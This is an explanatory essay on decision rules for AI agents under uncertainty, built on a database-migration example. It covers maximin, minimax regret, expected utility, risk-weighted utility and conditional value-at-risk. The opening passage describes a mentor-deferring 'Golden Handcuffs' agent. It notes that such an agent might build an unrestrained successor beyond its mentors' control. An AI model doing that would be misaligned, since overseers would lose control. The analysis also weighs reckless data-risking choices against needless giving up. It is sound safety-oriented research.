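An agent can't use maximin without a list of what could go wrong, and in an unfamiliar setting it doesn't have one. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that is wary of anything new and hands control to a trusted mentor when its prospects look poor. The mentor can be a human operator or another AI system.

The agent learns from rewards and maximizes expected reward, so it does not use maximin. Its pessimism comes from its beliefs. The real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts out believing they could be as low as −*L*, where *L* is large. After a long run of good rewards, it believes it has little to gain from a novel plan and much to lose.

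The agent considers roughly every environment that a computer program could simulate, and it gives more weight to those with shorter programs. These include environments that behave normally until a certain event happens and then pay −*L* forever. If the event has never happened, experience can't rule them out. If it is also simple to describe, they carry noticeable weight. When the agent gives probability *P* to such a permanent disaster, the most it can expect is:

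value ≤ 1 − (*L* + 1) × *P*

A mentor takes over whenever the value falls to −1 or below. With *L* = 999, a 0.2% chance of disaster is enough to trigger this.

Mentors also take over at random, so that the agent can learn from strategies it would not have tried itself. At step *t*, this happens with probability *t* to the power of −⅓, which is one in 10 at step 1,000 and one in 100 at step 1,000,000. Each takeover lasts several steps, and the takeovers slowly grow longer.

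Ebtekar and Cohen prove two results about this agent:

- It eventually performs about as well as its best mentor, or better, almost all of the time. The number of steps at which it falls noticeably short grows at most slightly faster than *T* to the power of ⅔, where *T* is the total number of steps.
- If *L* is large enough, the agent's own reward-seeking part is never the first to trigger a given simple event. Only a mentor can do so. Each additional bit needed to describe the event doubles the *L* that this requires.

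The performance result measures regret, which here means how far the agent falls short of the best mentor. Both results assume the true environment is among those the agent considers. The safety result protects people only if the mentors never cause the harmful event, even when they take over in a situation the agent has created.

In the migration, "migrate without a backup" is probably simple enough to describe that, with a large enough *L*, an agent that had never seen it done would leave the decision to a mentor. But "call the backup server a second time" is also simple, so the agent would have to leave the first retry to a mentor too. With a larger *L*, the agent is even more cautious and may need to see an action many times before taking it. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent cannot tell good novelty from bad, and that this may keep it from achievements beyond its mentors'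 abilities.

No computer can run the agent exactly, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, and Ebtekar and Cohen report no experiments with an approximation. They also point out that the agent might build a successor without the same restraints, and a mentor who then took control of the original agent might have no power over the new one.

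## Does minimizing regret avoid both errors?

Maximin makes the migration agent give up to save one point, although giving up costs eight points if the backup server returns. Minimax regret counts both losses. The regret of a strategy in a given environment is the amount by which it falls short of the best strategy for that environment:

regret(σ, γ) = the highest p(σ′, γ) over all strategies σ′, minus p(σ, γ)

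The rule selects the strategy whose largest regret is smallest. Sinn (1980) traces it to Niehans in 1948 and the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951. In the migration, the best payoffs in the three environments are 10, 8 and 2, which gives these regrets:

| Strategy | Backup returns | Backup stays down, disk sound | Backup stays down, disk faulty | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RETRY | 0 | 7 | 1 | 7 |
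| STOP | 8 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| FORCE | 0 | 0 | 102 | 102 |

An agent that minimizes regret retries the server and reports the problem if it gets no answer, so it avoids both errors here. Minimizing regret rules out FORCE because it factors in how bad data loss is, which dominance does not, and it rules out STOP because it also factors in the value of a successful migration.

This result depends on having payoffs. With a yes-or-no goal, every regret is either 0 or 1, and only a dominant strategy has a largest regret of 0. In the migration, FORCE is dominant, so minimizing regret would select it. If no strategy is dominant, as in matching pennies, every strategy has a largest regret of 1, so minimizing regret gives no basis for choosing between them.

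Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, calls the quantity "loss" because he found "regret" too charged with emotion. One of his examples shows how the rule differs from maximin. Three coins are either two pennies and a dime or two dimes and a penny. A player must guess whether the odd coin is a penny or a dime, and a wrong guess costs 8. Looking at one coin first costs 1. The player also pays a tax of 10 if the odd coin is a penny and receives a bonus of 20 if it is a dime.

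Under maximin, the player should always guess "penny" without looking, because the worst case is that the odd coin is a penny, and no strategy does better than −10 in that case. Minimax regret leaves out the tax and the bonus, because the player can't affect either. Under this rule, the player should look at a random coin and guess the other kind. This guess is wrong one time in three, so the average loss is 1 + 8/3, or about 3.7, whichever coin is the odd one. Without looking, the lowest average loss the player can guarantee is 4.

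### Flipping a coin over the database

Savage's version of the rule allows random choices, with odd results. Suppose someone can take or decline an even-money bet. Either decision could be wrong by the same amount, so under the rule they should flip a fair coin. In the early 1950s, Savage imagined such a bet that the internal combustion engine would be obsolete in American cars by 1970. The rule still leads to a coin flip, although he expected his readers to be confident that the engine would survive.

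He defends the rule only for cases where its largest possible loss is small compared with what the other serious options could lose in believable circumstances. In a preface dated 1971, he lists minimax rules among the ill-founded devices of statistics.

Under this rule, an agent that can choose at random is also slightly reckless in the migration. To minimize its largest average regret, it chooses STOP about 73% of the time, RETRY 21% and FORCE 6%. This lowers the largest average regret from 7 to about 5.9, but the agent destroys the data one time in 18 if the server stays down and the disk is faulty.

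### How a rejected option changes the choice

Minimizing regret has a more serious defect that appears even without random choices. Suppose the agent thinks of a fourth strategy, BORROW, which copies the database over the backup server's network connection. If the server returns, the copying interferes with it and both jobs fail, for a payoff of −5. If the server stays down and the disk is sound, the copy finishes early, for a payoff of 12. If the server stays down and the disk is faulty, the copy fails and someone has to clean up, for a payoff of −5.

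| Strategy | Backup returns | Backup stays down, disk sound | Backup stays down, disk faulty | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RETRY | 0 | 11 | 1 | 11 |
| STOP | 8 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| FORCE | 0 | 4 | 102 | 102 |
| BORROW | 15 | 0 | 7 | 15 |

The agent now gives up because adding BORROW raised the standard of comparison in the second environment from 8 to 12. It doesn't use BORROW, and it has learned nothing new about the server or the disk.

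FORCE already affects the choice in the same way. Without it, the largest regrets would be 1 for RETRY and 8 for STOP, which would favor RETRY much more clearly. If FORCE scored more than 9 on a sound disk instead of 8, the agent would choose STOP even without BORROW.

BORROW shows how much was at stake if the disk is sound, but neither RETRY nor STOP can obtain those 12 points, so they are a poor reason to switch from one to the other. The defect matters less if a designer fixes the list of strategies in advance. An agent that thinks up its own plans could change its choice each time it adds a bad one, and anyone who can suggest plans to it could steer that choice.

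### Regret in games played on graphs

In a task with many steps, regret also depends on what the environment would have done if the agent had acted differently. *Reactive Synthesis Without Regret* (Hunter, Pérez and Raskin, 2015) studies this in games on graphs. The agent compares its payoff with the best payoff any strategy could have earned against the same environment strategy, so its regret depends on which environment strategies are considered possible.

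In their main example, an agent repeatedly chooses between two routes. Each time, the environment either sends it back to choose again or lets it through for good. The payoff is the average reward per step in the long run:

| Route | Sent back every time | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 |
| B | ½ | 1 |

Three assumptions about the environment lead to three different strategies:

- Each route is permanently open or permanently closed. The agent should try A once and switch to B for good if the environment sends it back. Its regret is 0, because one wasted attempt doesn't affect a long-run average.
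- The environment follows a fixed sequence of moves, whichever route the agent takes. The agent should always take A. If the way ever opens, it earns 2, and otherwise it earns 0 when it could have had ½. The largest regret is ½.
- The environment may use any strategy. The agent should always take B, with a largest regret of 1½.

For the last case, Hunter and colleagues recommend always taking A and give its regret as 1. They overlook an environment that sends the agent back until it has visited B once and then lets it through on A. Always taking A earns 0 there when 2 was available, so its regret is 2. Always taking B earns at least ½, so its regret is at most 1½. Maximin also chooses B, so minimizing regret here doesn't avoid planning for the worst case.

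The first assumption fits a disk that is either sound or faulty from the start. Hunter and colleagues illustrate it with the Canadian traveller's problem, in which a driver looks for a short route without knowing which roads snow has closed. The second fits disturbances that do not depend on what the system does. For yes-or-no goals, *Non-Zero Sum Games for Reactive Synthesis* (Brenguier, Clemente and colleagues, 2015) equates regret minimization under the second assumption with Damm and Finkbeiner's remorse-free strategies.

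When the environment may use any strategy, a program can find the lowest regret by solving ordinary worst-case games:

1. For each move of the agent, find the most it could have earned by moving differently at that point, if the environment had then cooperated fully.
2. Choose a cap *b*, and delete every move for which this amount is above *b*.
3. Find the highest payoff the agent can guarantee with the remaining moves. The regret is at most *b* minus that payoff.
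4. Repeat for each possible *b*, and keep the lowest result.

In the example, the most the agent could have earned by choosing the other route is always 2, and it can guarantee ½. The difference confirms the regret of 1½.

This computation takes polynomial time if the payoff is the highest or lowest reward in a run. For long-run averages, it is as hard as solving the corresponding worst-case game. The narrower assumptions about the environment make the problem harder, because the agent can learn from what it has seen. If the environment always responds the same way at each position, the problem is in PSPACE, so it needs only polynomial memory but may take exponential time. If the environment follows a fixed sequence, the problem is EXPTIME-complete for highest or lowest rewards. For long-run averages, it is undecidable unless the designer limits the agent's memory in advance, which means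 no program can solve every case.

### Robots that give people a chance to help

Muvvala, Amorese and Lahijanian (2022), in *Let's Collaborate*, tested regret minimization on a robot arm that can again work either near a human, where the work is cheap unless the human interferes, or on the far side of the table, out of the human's reach, where it takes more energy. In a simple version of the arch-building task, the energy costs and regrets are:

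| Where the robot builds | Cost if the human interferes | Cost if the human does not | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the human | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Away from the human | 5 | 5 | 4 |

A robot that prepares for the worst case builds away from the human, while one that minimizes regret builds near the human, because that could save 4 units and would waste at most 2. If interference raised the cost to 10, the regret of building near the human would be 5, so the second robot would also build away from the human.

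The robot also had to finish every task within a fixed energy budget, whatever the human did. In the arch run, which had a budget of 10, it started near the human, who removed a support. The robot then moved to the far side and finished there, using 6 units of energy instead of the 4 that the worst-case strategy would have used.

In another run, the robot had to line up three blocks with a budget of 20 units. This would take 12 units on the far side, but only 2 near the human if the human cooperated. The human interfered at first, so the robot moved away. When the human later moved a block in a way that made cooperation possible again, the robot used the opportunity to complete the line.

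These runs show that the robot gives people a chance to help and retreats when they don't. They do not show how often this saves energy with ordinary users, and in the arch run it used more. The budget also ensured that seeking cooperation could never make the robot fail its task, a guarantee the migration agent does not have.

The method takes a lot of memory because the robot must track how much of its budget it has used and how much it could have saved. For the arch, raising the budget from 10 to 18 increased memory use from about 6 GB to 22 GB. Muvvala and Lahijanian (2023), in *Efficient Symbolic Approaches for Quantitative Reactive Synthesis with Finite Tasks*, reduced memory use by storing the game as logical formulas. In their tests, the older program needed more than 9 GB at a budget of 35 and ran out of memory beyond that, while the new one handled a budget of 80 with at most 860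 MB. They also used the new program to have a real robot spell "ARIA LAB" with five movable boxes, with a human helping by moving the R.

### Two other rules that choose RETRY

Minimax regret is not the only rule that chooses well in the original migration table. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed another in 1951, as *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) recounts. It averages a strategy's best and worst payoffs, using an optimism index α between 0 and 1:

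score(σ) = α × best payoff + (1 − α) × worst payoff

RETRY scores 1 + 9α, STOP scores 2, and FORCE scores 110α − 100, so RETRY scores highest whenever α is above 1/9 and below 1. But the rule considers only each strategy's best and worst scores. A strategy that scores 10 in one environment and 1 in 999 others therefore ties with a strategy that scores 10 in 999 environments and 1 in the remaining one.

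A rule named after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives every environment the same probability and compares the strategies' averages. RETRY averages 4, STOP 2 and FORCE about −27. However, these averages depend on how the designer divides up the environments. If the designer splits "disk sound" into eight cases, one for each model of disk, the average for RETRY falls to 1.9 and the agent chooses STOP. With sixteen models, FORCE averages 2.1 and the agent chooses it, risking the data, although nothing about the server or the disk has changed.

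### Milnor's axioms

The mathematician John Milnor compared such rules by the general conditions, or axioms, that they satisfy. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, first circulated this work as a research memorandum, and a version appeared in a book in 1954. Four conditions separate the rules discussed here:

- Added options: a new strategy does not change how the agent ranks the old ones.
- Split cases: dividing one environment into two with identical payoffs changes nothing.
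- Uniform bonus: adding the same amount to every strategy's payoff in one environment changes nothing.
- Strict dominance: a strategy ranks above any strategy that it dominates.

Cordone (2024), in *Decision Methods and Models*, checks the rules against the first three conditions, and Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, covers the last:

| Condition | Maximin | Hurwicz | Equal probabilities | Minimax regret |
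|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added options | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Breaks |
| Split cases | Keeps | Keeps | Breaks | Keeps |
| Uniform bonus | Breaks | Breaks | Keeps | Keeps |
| Strict dominance | Breaks | Breaks | Keeps | Breaks |

A small change to the migration shows how maximin violates the uniform bonus condition. Suppose the operator has to pay a fee worth 8 points whenever the backup server returns, whatever the agent does. STOP then scores −6 in that environment and RETRY scores 2, so the fee makes maximin switch from STOP to RETRY.

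Violations of strict dominance are less serious. Maximin, Hurwicz's rule and minimax regret can rank a dominated strategy equal to the one that dominates it, but never above it. Savage's remedy is to discard dominated strategies when several tie.

### Why no rule keeps them all

Gustafsson gives a short proof that no rule can satisfy every condition. It also assumes that rankings are transitive, and that two strategies rank equally if swapping the payoffs of two cases turns one into the other. This second assumption is plausible when the agent has no reason to think either case more likely. Start with two cases. Strategy A scores 2 and 1, and strategy B scores 1 and 2, so they rank equally. Now split the second case in two and add a strategy C:

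| Strategy | Case 1 | Case 2a | Case 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 |

A and B must still rank equally, because neither splitting a case nor adding an option is allowed to change their ranking. B and C also rank equally, because swapping B's payoffs in cases 1 and 2b gives C. By transitivity, A and C rank equally. But C never does worse than A and does better in case 2a, so strict dominance requires C to rank above A.

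Critics often reject equal probabilities because the result depends on how the cases are divided. Gustafsson concludes that this objection proves too much, because it applies to any rule that keeps the other conditions. A designer could instead weaken strict dominance, so that a strategy must rank higher only if it does better in every case. This removes the contradiction, but Hurwicz proved that a rule meeting similar conditions must treat strategies with the same best and worst payoffs as equally good, regardless of their payoffs in between.

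Another response is to deny that rationality requires all the conditions. Schwarz points out that philosophers have disputed several of them, including added options, which polite people may have reason to violate. A guest might take a slice of cake when two are left but not when only one is. This hardly helps minimax regret, though, because adding BORROW doesn't change what it means to retry the server.

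In *A trichotomy of attitudes for decision-making under complete ignorance*, Congar and Maniquet instead require transitivity for strict preferences but not for ties. Exactly three rules then satisfy their other conditions, which include split cases and a strong form of dominance. One is cautious, one is its adventurous counterpart, and one combines the two. The cautious rule ignores the environments in which two strategies score the same and compares their worst payoffs in the rest. It would still choose STOP over RETRY, because STOP's worst payoff there is one point higher.

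The economist Ken Binmore doubts that one rule could suit every situation. In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Binmore (2017) compares applying one set of axioms everywhere to insisting on flat geometry for a round earth. For an AI agent, the choice of rule therefore depends partly on what is stable in its task. Minimax regret is unsuitable if the agent keeps inventing new plans, and assigning equal probabilities is unsuitable if the list of environments is arbitrary. Maximin and Hurwicz's rule can be used in both cases, but their answers can change because of gains and losses the agent cannot affect.

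## What changes when the agent assigns probabilities?

Maximin, Hurwicz's rule and minimax regret give the same advice to an agent with ten years of disk records as to an agent with none. An agent that has some idea how likely each environment is can weight each payoff by its probability. If P(γ) is the probability of environment γ, the expected utility of a strategy is its average payoff:

EU(σ) = the sum of P(γ) × p(σ, γ) over all γ in Γ

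Suppose the backup server returns with a probability of 30%. RETRY then averages 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7, and STOP scores 2 in every case. The average for FORCE depends on how likely the third environment is, in which the server stays down and the disk is faulty:

| Probability of the third environment | RETRY | STOP | FORCE | Highest average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.70 | 2.00 | 7.52 | FORCE |
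| 3% | 3.70 | 2.00 | 5.36 | FORCE |
| 6% | 3.70 | 2.00 | 2.12 | RETRY |

Compared with RETRY, FORCE gains 7 points if the disk is sound and loses 101 if it is faulty. The choice between them switches when the third environment has a probability of about 4.5%, so a small error in this estimate can determine whether the agent risks the data.

Such errors are easy to make. Suppose the true figure is 6%. The disk is then faulty on about 8.6% of the nights when the server stays down, and there is about a one-in-six chance that 20 forced migrations on such nights will all succeed. After 20 successes, an agent could settle on 1% and keep forcing migrations until it lost a database. If it used a set of probabilities, as Gilboa and Schmeidler propose, it could include both 1% and 6%.

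### Why maximize an average?

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two kinds of argument for expected utility. One starts from conditions that a rational person's preferences should meet, and the other appeals to long-run practical benefits.

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern developed the best-known argument from conditions in the 1940s. In its usual form it has four:

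- Completeness: of any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: a person who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: a preference between two gambles stays the same when both are mixed with a third gamble in the same proportions.

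If a person's preferences meet all four conditions, we can assign each outcome a number, called its utility for that person, so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. Savage later derived both utilities and probabilities from a person's choices. Under his central condition, the sure-thing principle, a person choosing between two strategies should ignore any environment in which they have the same result. RETRY and FORCE both score 10 if the server returns, so the choice between them should depend only on what happens if the server stays down. Savage's conditions make a person's beliefs coherent but not necessarily accurate. Two people can meet all of them even if one believes that disks almost never fail and the other believes that most do.

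The theory also gives the payoffs in the migration table a testable meaning. A prompt report is worth 2, a migration with a backup 10, and lost data −100. An operator with these utilities would be indifferent between a certain report and a gamble with a 92.7% chance of a safe migration and a 7.3% chance of losing the data. Many operators would refuse that gamble. If an operator would accept at most a 0.1% chance of losing the data, the loss has a utility of about −8,000, and FORCE beats RETRY only if the third environment is less than about 0.06% likely. An agent that maximizes expected utility can therefore act recklessly if either its utilities or its probabilities are wrong.

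The long-run argument for maximizing expected value is that over many independent choices, the average result almost certainly comes close to the expected one. This is a good reason for an insurer, but a weaker one for an agent that will migrate a database only once.

### Beliefs that justify a strategy

Dominance makes no use of probabilities, but it has a close connection to expected utility. Wald established the connection for statistical decisions, in a result called the complete class theorem, and the economist David Pearce proved a version for games in 1984. Suppose there are finitely many strategies and environments, and that a belief assigns a probability to each environment. A belief rules nothing out if all these probabilities are above zero. Then:

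σ maximizes expected utility for some belief that rules nothing out if and only if no strategy, and no random mixture of strategies, dominates σ.

A dominated strategy σ is not optimal under any belief that assigns every environment positive probability. The strategy or mixture that dominates σ does at least as well as σ in every environment and better in at least one. Because that environment has positive probability, σ has a lower average.

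The other direction uses geometry. Each strategy is a point whose coordinates are its payoffs in the different environments. The mixtures fill the space between these points, forming a solid with flat faces. If nothing in the solid dominates σ, then σ lies on its surface, and some plane touches the solid at σ without cutting into it. Because the faces are flat, we can choose a plane that gives every coordinate a positive weight. Scaled to add up to 1, these weights are the belief for which σ is optimal.

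Each of the three migration strategies has such a belief:

| Backup returns | Disk sound | Disk faulty | RETRY | STOP | FORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 64% | 6% | **3.70** | 2.00 | 2.12 |
| 5% | 85% | 10% | 1.45 | **2.00** | −2.70 |
| 30% | 69% | 1% | 3.70 | 2.00 | **7.52** |

The theorem has to include mixtures because a mixture can dominate a strategy that no single strategy dominates. For example, in two environments, strategy A scores 10 and 0, B scores 0 and 10, and C scores 4 in both. Neither A nor B dominates C, but choosing between them with a fair coin averages 5 in both environments. C is not optimal under any belief about the environments, because under every belief at least one of A and B has an expected score of 5 or more.

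With a yes-or-no goal, any strategy σ that is dominated by a mixture is also dominated by a single strategy in that mixture. Wherever σ succeeds, the mixture must succeed with certainty, so every strategy in it must succeed there too. The mixture must also do better than σ somewhere, so at least one of its strategies succeeds in an environment where σ fails, and that strategy dominates σ.

The theorem explains why non-dominated strategies can be reckless. If a designer asks only for a non-dominated strategy, the agent may act on any belief that gives every environment some chance, including the belief that disks fail once in a million years. To rule out FORCE, the designer must also restrict the agent's beliefs.

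In infinite problems, the connection between being non-dominated and being optimal for some belief does not always hold. In Basset and colleagues' game, a player receives 2 if another player helps, 1 for giving up, and 0 for asking forever without getting help. Asking forever is non-dominated, but it is not optimal for any belief that gives "help never comes" a probability above zero. A player who gives up after enough tries is very unlikely to miss help that would have come later, and avoids the risk of ending with 0.

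With probabilities, the player can also work out when to stop, which it could not do using dominance. Suppose the player loses 0.01 points with each request. It thinks there is a 50% chance that the other player never helps, and that otherwise each request has a 50% chance of success. After five failures, the next request has about a 1.5% chance of success, so the player should try again. After six, the chance is about 0.8%, so the player should stop.

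### Knowing what is possible but not how likely

An agent may know which events are possible and that the environment picks among them at random, but not how likely each one is. *Beyond strong-cyclic* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2022) adapts best-effort strategies to this case. It keeps the values winning, pending and losing, but a strategy is now winning at a history if it succeeds from there with probability 1, and losing if it succeeds with probability 0. A strategy is stochastic best-effort if it has the highest available value at every history it can reach.

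In the paper's example, a casino offers an agent free money that it can use only to place one of two bets. The agent doesn't know the chance of winning either bet, or even which is more likely to win. It should still take the money and place one of the bets, because it can't win if it refuses.

Randomness can make best-effort strategies safer. Suppose the migration has no deadline, and each call to the backup server has at least a 10% chance of success. An agent that keeps calling will get through with probability 1, and the chance that the first 44 calls all fail is below 1%. When some strategy achieves the goal with probability 1, the stochastic best-effort strategies are exactly those that do so. A forced migration may fail, so it is not one of them. If the server were a hostile player that could refuse forever, retrying would not guarantee success, and a forced migration would still be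 non-dominated.

With a deadline and only one retry, no strategy succeeds with probability 1, so FORCE qualifies again and RETRY does not. The agent also needs to be right that every call has a real chance of succeeding. If the server has burnt out, an agent that assumes this will keep calling it forever.

A strategy that maximizes the probability of success is always stochastic best-effort, but a stochastic best-effort strategy may not maximize that probability. If one action succeeds with probability 7/10 and another with 1/10, both are stochastic best-effort. Stochastic best-effort strategies always exist, while optimal ones may not. Aminof and colleagues describe a task in which acting at once succeeds with probability 1/3, acting after one step with 2/5, and acting after two steps with 3/7. The probability approaches 1/2 but never reaches it, so waiting one step longer is always better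 and no strategy is optimal. Every strategy that is certain to act eventually is still stochastic best-effort.

The criterion is also easy to apply to LTL and LTLf goals. A designer can assume that all possible results of an action are equally likely, and use standard tools to compute a finite-memory strategy that maximizes the chance of success. That strategy is stochastic best-effort whatever the true probabilities are, as long as the list of possible results is right and none of their probabilities falls towards zero over time. The assumed probabilities only affect which best-effort strategy the tools find.

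A later paper defines the term by dominance instead. In *Stochastic Best-Effort Strategies for Borel Goals* (2023), Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues consider all ways of assigning probabilities to the possible events, including probabilities that depend on everything that has happened so far. One strategy dominates another if its chance of success is at least as high under every assignment and higher under at least one. A strategy is non-dominated exactly when it meets two conditions at every history it can reach:

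1. If some strategy succeeds with probability 1 under every assignment, this one does too.
2. If some strategy has a chance of success under at least one assignment, this one does too.

A non-dominated strategy provably exists for every Borel goal, a very broad class that includes all LTL goals. For LTL goals, finding one is 2EXPTIME-complete, so in the worst case it is no harder than finding an optimal strategy when the probabilities are known. If the agent knows the exact probabilities, only one assignment remains, so the non-dominated strategies are the optimal ones, provided an optimal strategy exists.

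The two definitions can differ for goals that LTL cannot express. In one example, an agent chooses between two random walks and succeeds if its walk ever gets one step left of its starting point. The first walk moves left with an unknown probability *p*, and the second moves left with probability 1 − *p*. If *p* is 3/4, the first walk succeeds with probability 1 and the second with probability 1/3. If *p* is 1/4, the results reverse. No choice gives the highest probability of success in both cases, so no strategy meets the 2022 definition for all assignments. But both choices are non-dominated, so both meet the 2023 definition.

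Both papers count only success and failure, so neither definition gives any weight to the data that a failed migration destroys.

### When the average is not all that matters

Even an agent that knows all the probabilities and payoffs may hesitate to follow the average. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare three bets that all have an expected utility of about 4.5:

- Bet A: a coin toss that wins 10 or loses 1.
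- Bet B: a coin toss that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001.
- Bet C: a lottery with one chance in a million of winning 5.5 million, which otherwise loses 1.

If payoffs are measured in utility, an agent that maximizes expected utility is indifferent between a sure payoff and a gamble with the same average, but few others would be. A risk-averse agent prefers the sure payoff, and a risk-seeking agent prefers the gamble.

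The economist Maurice Allais showed in 1953 that ordinary preferences can conflict with expected utility. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No assignment of utilities can justify both choices, because each depends on whether an 11% chance of $1 million is better than a 10% chance of $5 million. People prefer the 11% chance when it makes the $1 million certain, but not when they will probably end up with nothing either way.

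The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility allows for such preferences. Thoma (2022), in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, gives the formula. List a strategy's possible payoffs from worst to best, u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ … ≤ uₙ. The agent is certain to get at least u₁, and each further step up the list adds something with a certain probability. A risk function *r* determines how much that probability counts:

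REU = u₁ + r(chance of at least u₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + … + r(chance of uₙ) × (uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent is risk-averse, because it weights uncertain improvements by less than their probability. This function yields both of Allais's preferences when the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 1 and 2. *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (2019) uses Buchak's theory only to describe and interpret how real people choose, not as a standard for how they should choose.

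In the migration, let the third environment have a probability of 3% and let r(p) = p²:

| Strategy | Risk-weighted calculation | Result | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| RETRY | 1 + 0.3² × 9 | 1.81 | 3.70 |
| STOP | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| FORCE | −100 + 0.97² × 108 + 0.3² × 2 | 1.80 | 5.36 |

Expected utility selects FORCE and the risk-weighted rule selects STOP. Because of the square, the 3% chance of disaster counts as about 6%, which is enough for the agent to reject the reckless option, FORCE. But the 30% chance that the server returns counts as only 9%, so a retry is no longer worth the possible loss of one point, and the agent gives up needlessly.

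A milder risk function can do better. If the third environment has a probability of 4% and r(p) = p^1.5, RETRY scores about 2.5, STOP 2 and FORCE 1.9, whereas expected utility would still select FORCE. This depends on the exact numbers, since at 3% no power of *p* selects RETRY. The agent instead switches directly from FORCE to STOP when the exponent rises to about 1.9.

A designer can also express risk aversion within expected utility theory, by having each additional gain add less utility than the last. Thoma points out that this satisfies all of the theory's conditions but cannot account for Allais's preferences. Utility then reflects the agent's attitude to risk as well as how good an outcome is.

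### Looking only at the worst few percent

Engineers and financial analysts often judge a strategy by its worst results alone. Shabadi and Alur (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions*, use two such measures, both based on the probability distribution of losses. The user chooses a risk level α, such as 5%:

- The value-at-risk is the smallest number that the loss stays at or below with a probability of at least 1 − α.
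- The conditional value-at-risk is the average loss in the worst α of cases.

In the migration example, losses count as negative payoffs. If the third environment has a probability of 3% and α is 5%, the value-at-risk of FORCE corresponds to a payoff of 8, because the agent scores at least 8 with a probability of 97%. The data loss falls within the 5% that this measure leaves out, so FORCE looks better than STOP. Conditional value-at-risk includes the data loss, so FORCE averages −56.8 in its worst 5% of cases, compared with 1 for RETRY and 2 for STOP.

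When α is close to 0, conditional value-at-risk depends only on the worst case, as maximin does, and when α is 1 it is the ordinary average. In this example, an agent using it chooses STOP when α is below 54% and FORCE when α is higher, but never RETRY. If the third environment has a probability of 6%, the agent chooses STOP for α up to about 79% and RETRY above that.

Shabadi and Alur apply both measures to tasks that several AI agents carry out in sequence. In one example, a drone has to fly from one room to another through either of two rooms in between. A different agent flies each leg, and its loss is larger the closer it comes to an obstacle. A route's loss is the largest loss on any of its legs, and the aim is to find the route with the smallest value-at-risk.

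Testing every route would take too long because the number of routes can grow exponentially with the number of agents. The algorithm instead divides the permitted risk among the legs of a route. For example, if one agent exceeds a certain loss at most 4% of the time and the next at most 6% of the time, the chance that one or both exceed it is at most 10%. The algorithm works through the graph of possible routes, tries different ways to divide the risk, and keeps the best partial route for each amount of risk used so far. It estimates the losses by running the agents repeatedly.

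In simulated navigation and box-carrying tasks, the algorithm found the same best route as a full search every time, and its estimates were off by at most a couple of percentage points. In one task with eight agents and a total risk of 10%, it allocated 2.3% to one agent and none to another. The guarantee that the estimates are close to the true value assumes that the agents' losses are independent. In a separate simulation, the estimates remained reasonable up to a correlation of 0.5 but broke down when the losses were perfectly correlated.

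All the agents in these experiments were control programs trained by trial and error. Shabadi and Alur note that language-model agents may not have a well-defined loss, so a designer may have to rely on costly and noisy judgments by people or other models. The method also compares only routes that complete the task. If the agent could instead do nothing and report the problem, minimizing harm alone would favour that option, just as maximin favours STOP.

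### Whose attitude to risk?

An AI agent usually takes risks with someone else's data, money or time. Thoma distinguishes three positions on how to choose for another person when reasonable people differ in their attitudes to risk. On the permissive view, the decision-maker may adopt any reasonable attitude. On the required view, there is one correct attitude for such choices, whatever the people involved think. On the deferential view, the decision-maker should adopt the attitude of the person affected.

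Philosophers' intuitions differ even when the decision-maker knows what the other person would choose. Buchak thinks we must defer to that person's attitude, while Luc Bovens finds it perfectly reasonable to choose more cautiously for others than they would choose for themselves. Thoma concludes that we can't settle the question by intuition alone. A review of experiments found that what people chose for others had little to do with what they predicted those others would choose, so observed behaviour doesn't reveal a strong norm of deference either.

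An agent often doesn't know its user's attitude to risk, and Buchak recommends that it then assume the most risk-averse attitude within reason. In her example, a carpool driver discovers that the back seat belts are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to drive anyway, but not to repair the belts and arrive late, even if all of them would have preferred to take the risk.

Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this rule counts the harm of exposing people to losses but not the harm of depriving them of gains. Their report includes an investment company's comparison of model portfolios from 1970 to 2014. Over that period, $10,000 would have grown to about $390,000 in the conservative portfolio and $892,000 in the aggressive one. The aggressive portfolio's worst loss was 44%, compared with 14% for the conservative one. An adviser who put every client in the conservative portfolio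 would have protected some of them from larger losses but deprived the rest of considerable gains.

Hecht (2021) goes further in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, arguing that people may sometimes choose a riskier option for someone else even if it has lower expected utility. This is easier to justify when the decision-maker and the person affected are both vulnerable and have only bad options. The migration would be closer to this case if the old machine were likely to fail before morning, because a report would no longer be a safe choice.

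Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that how much risk an agent should take depends on what kind of product it is. If it represents its user, for example by sending emails and arranging meetings in the user's name, it should take risks as the user would. If it is a tool for getting a result, developers can offer a few versions with different risk profiles and publish their track records. An AI travel agent, for example, might come with figures for missed flights and hours spent waiting in airports. In either case, developers may have to rule out some attitudes to risk as unreasonable, just as a self-driving car should not copy an owner who cuts across lanes of traffic.

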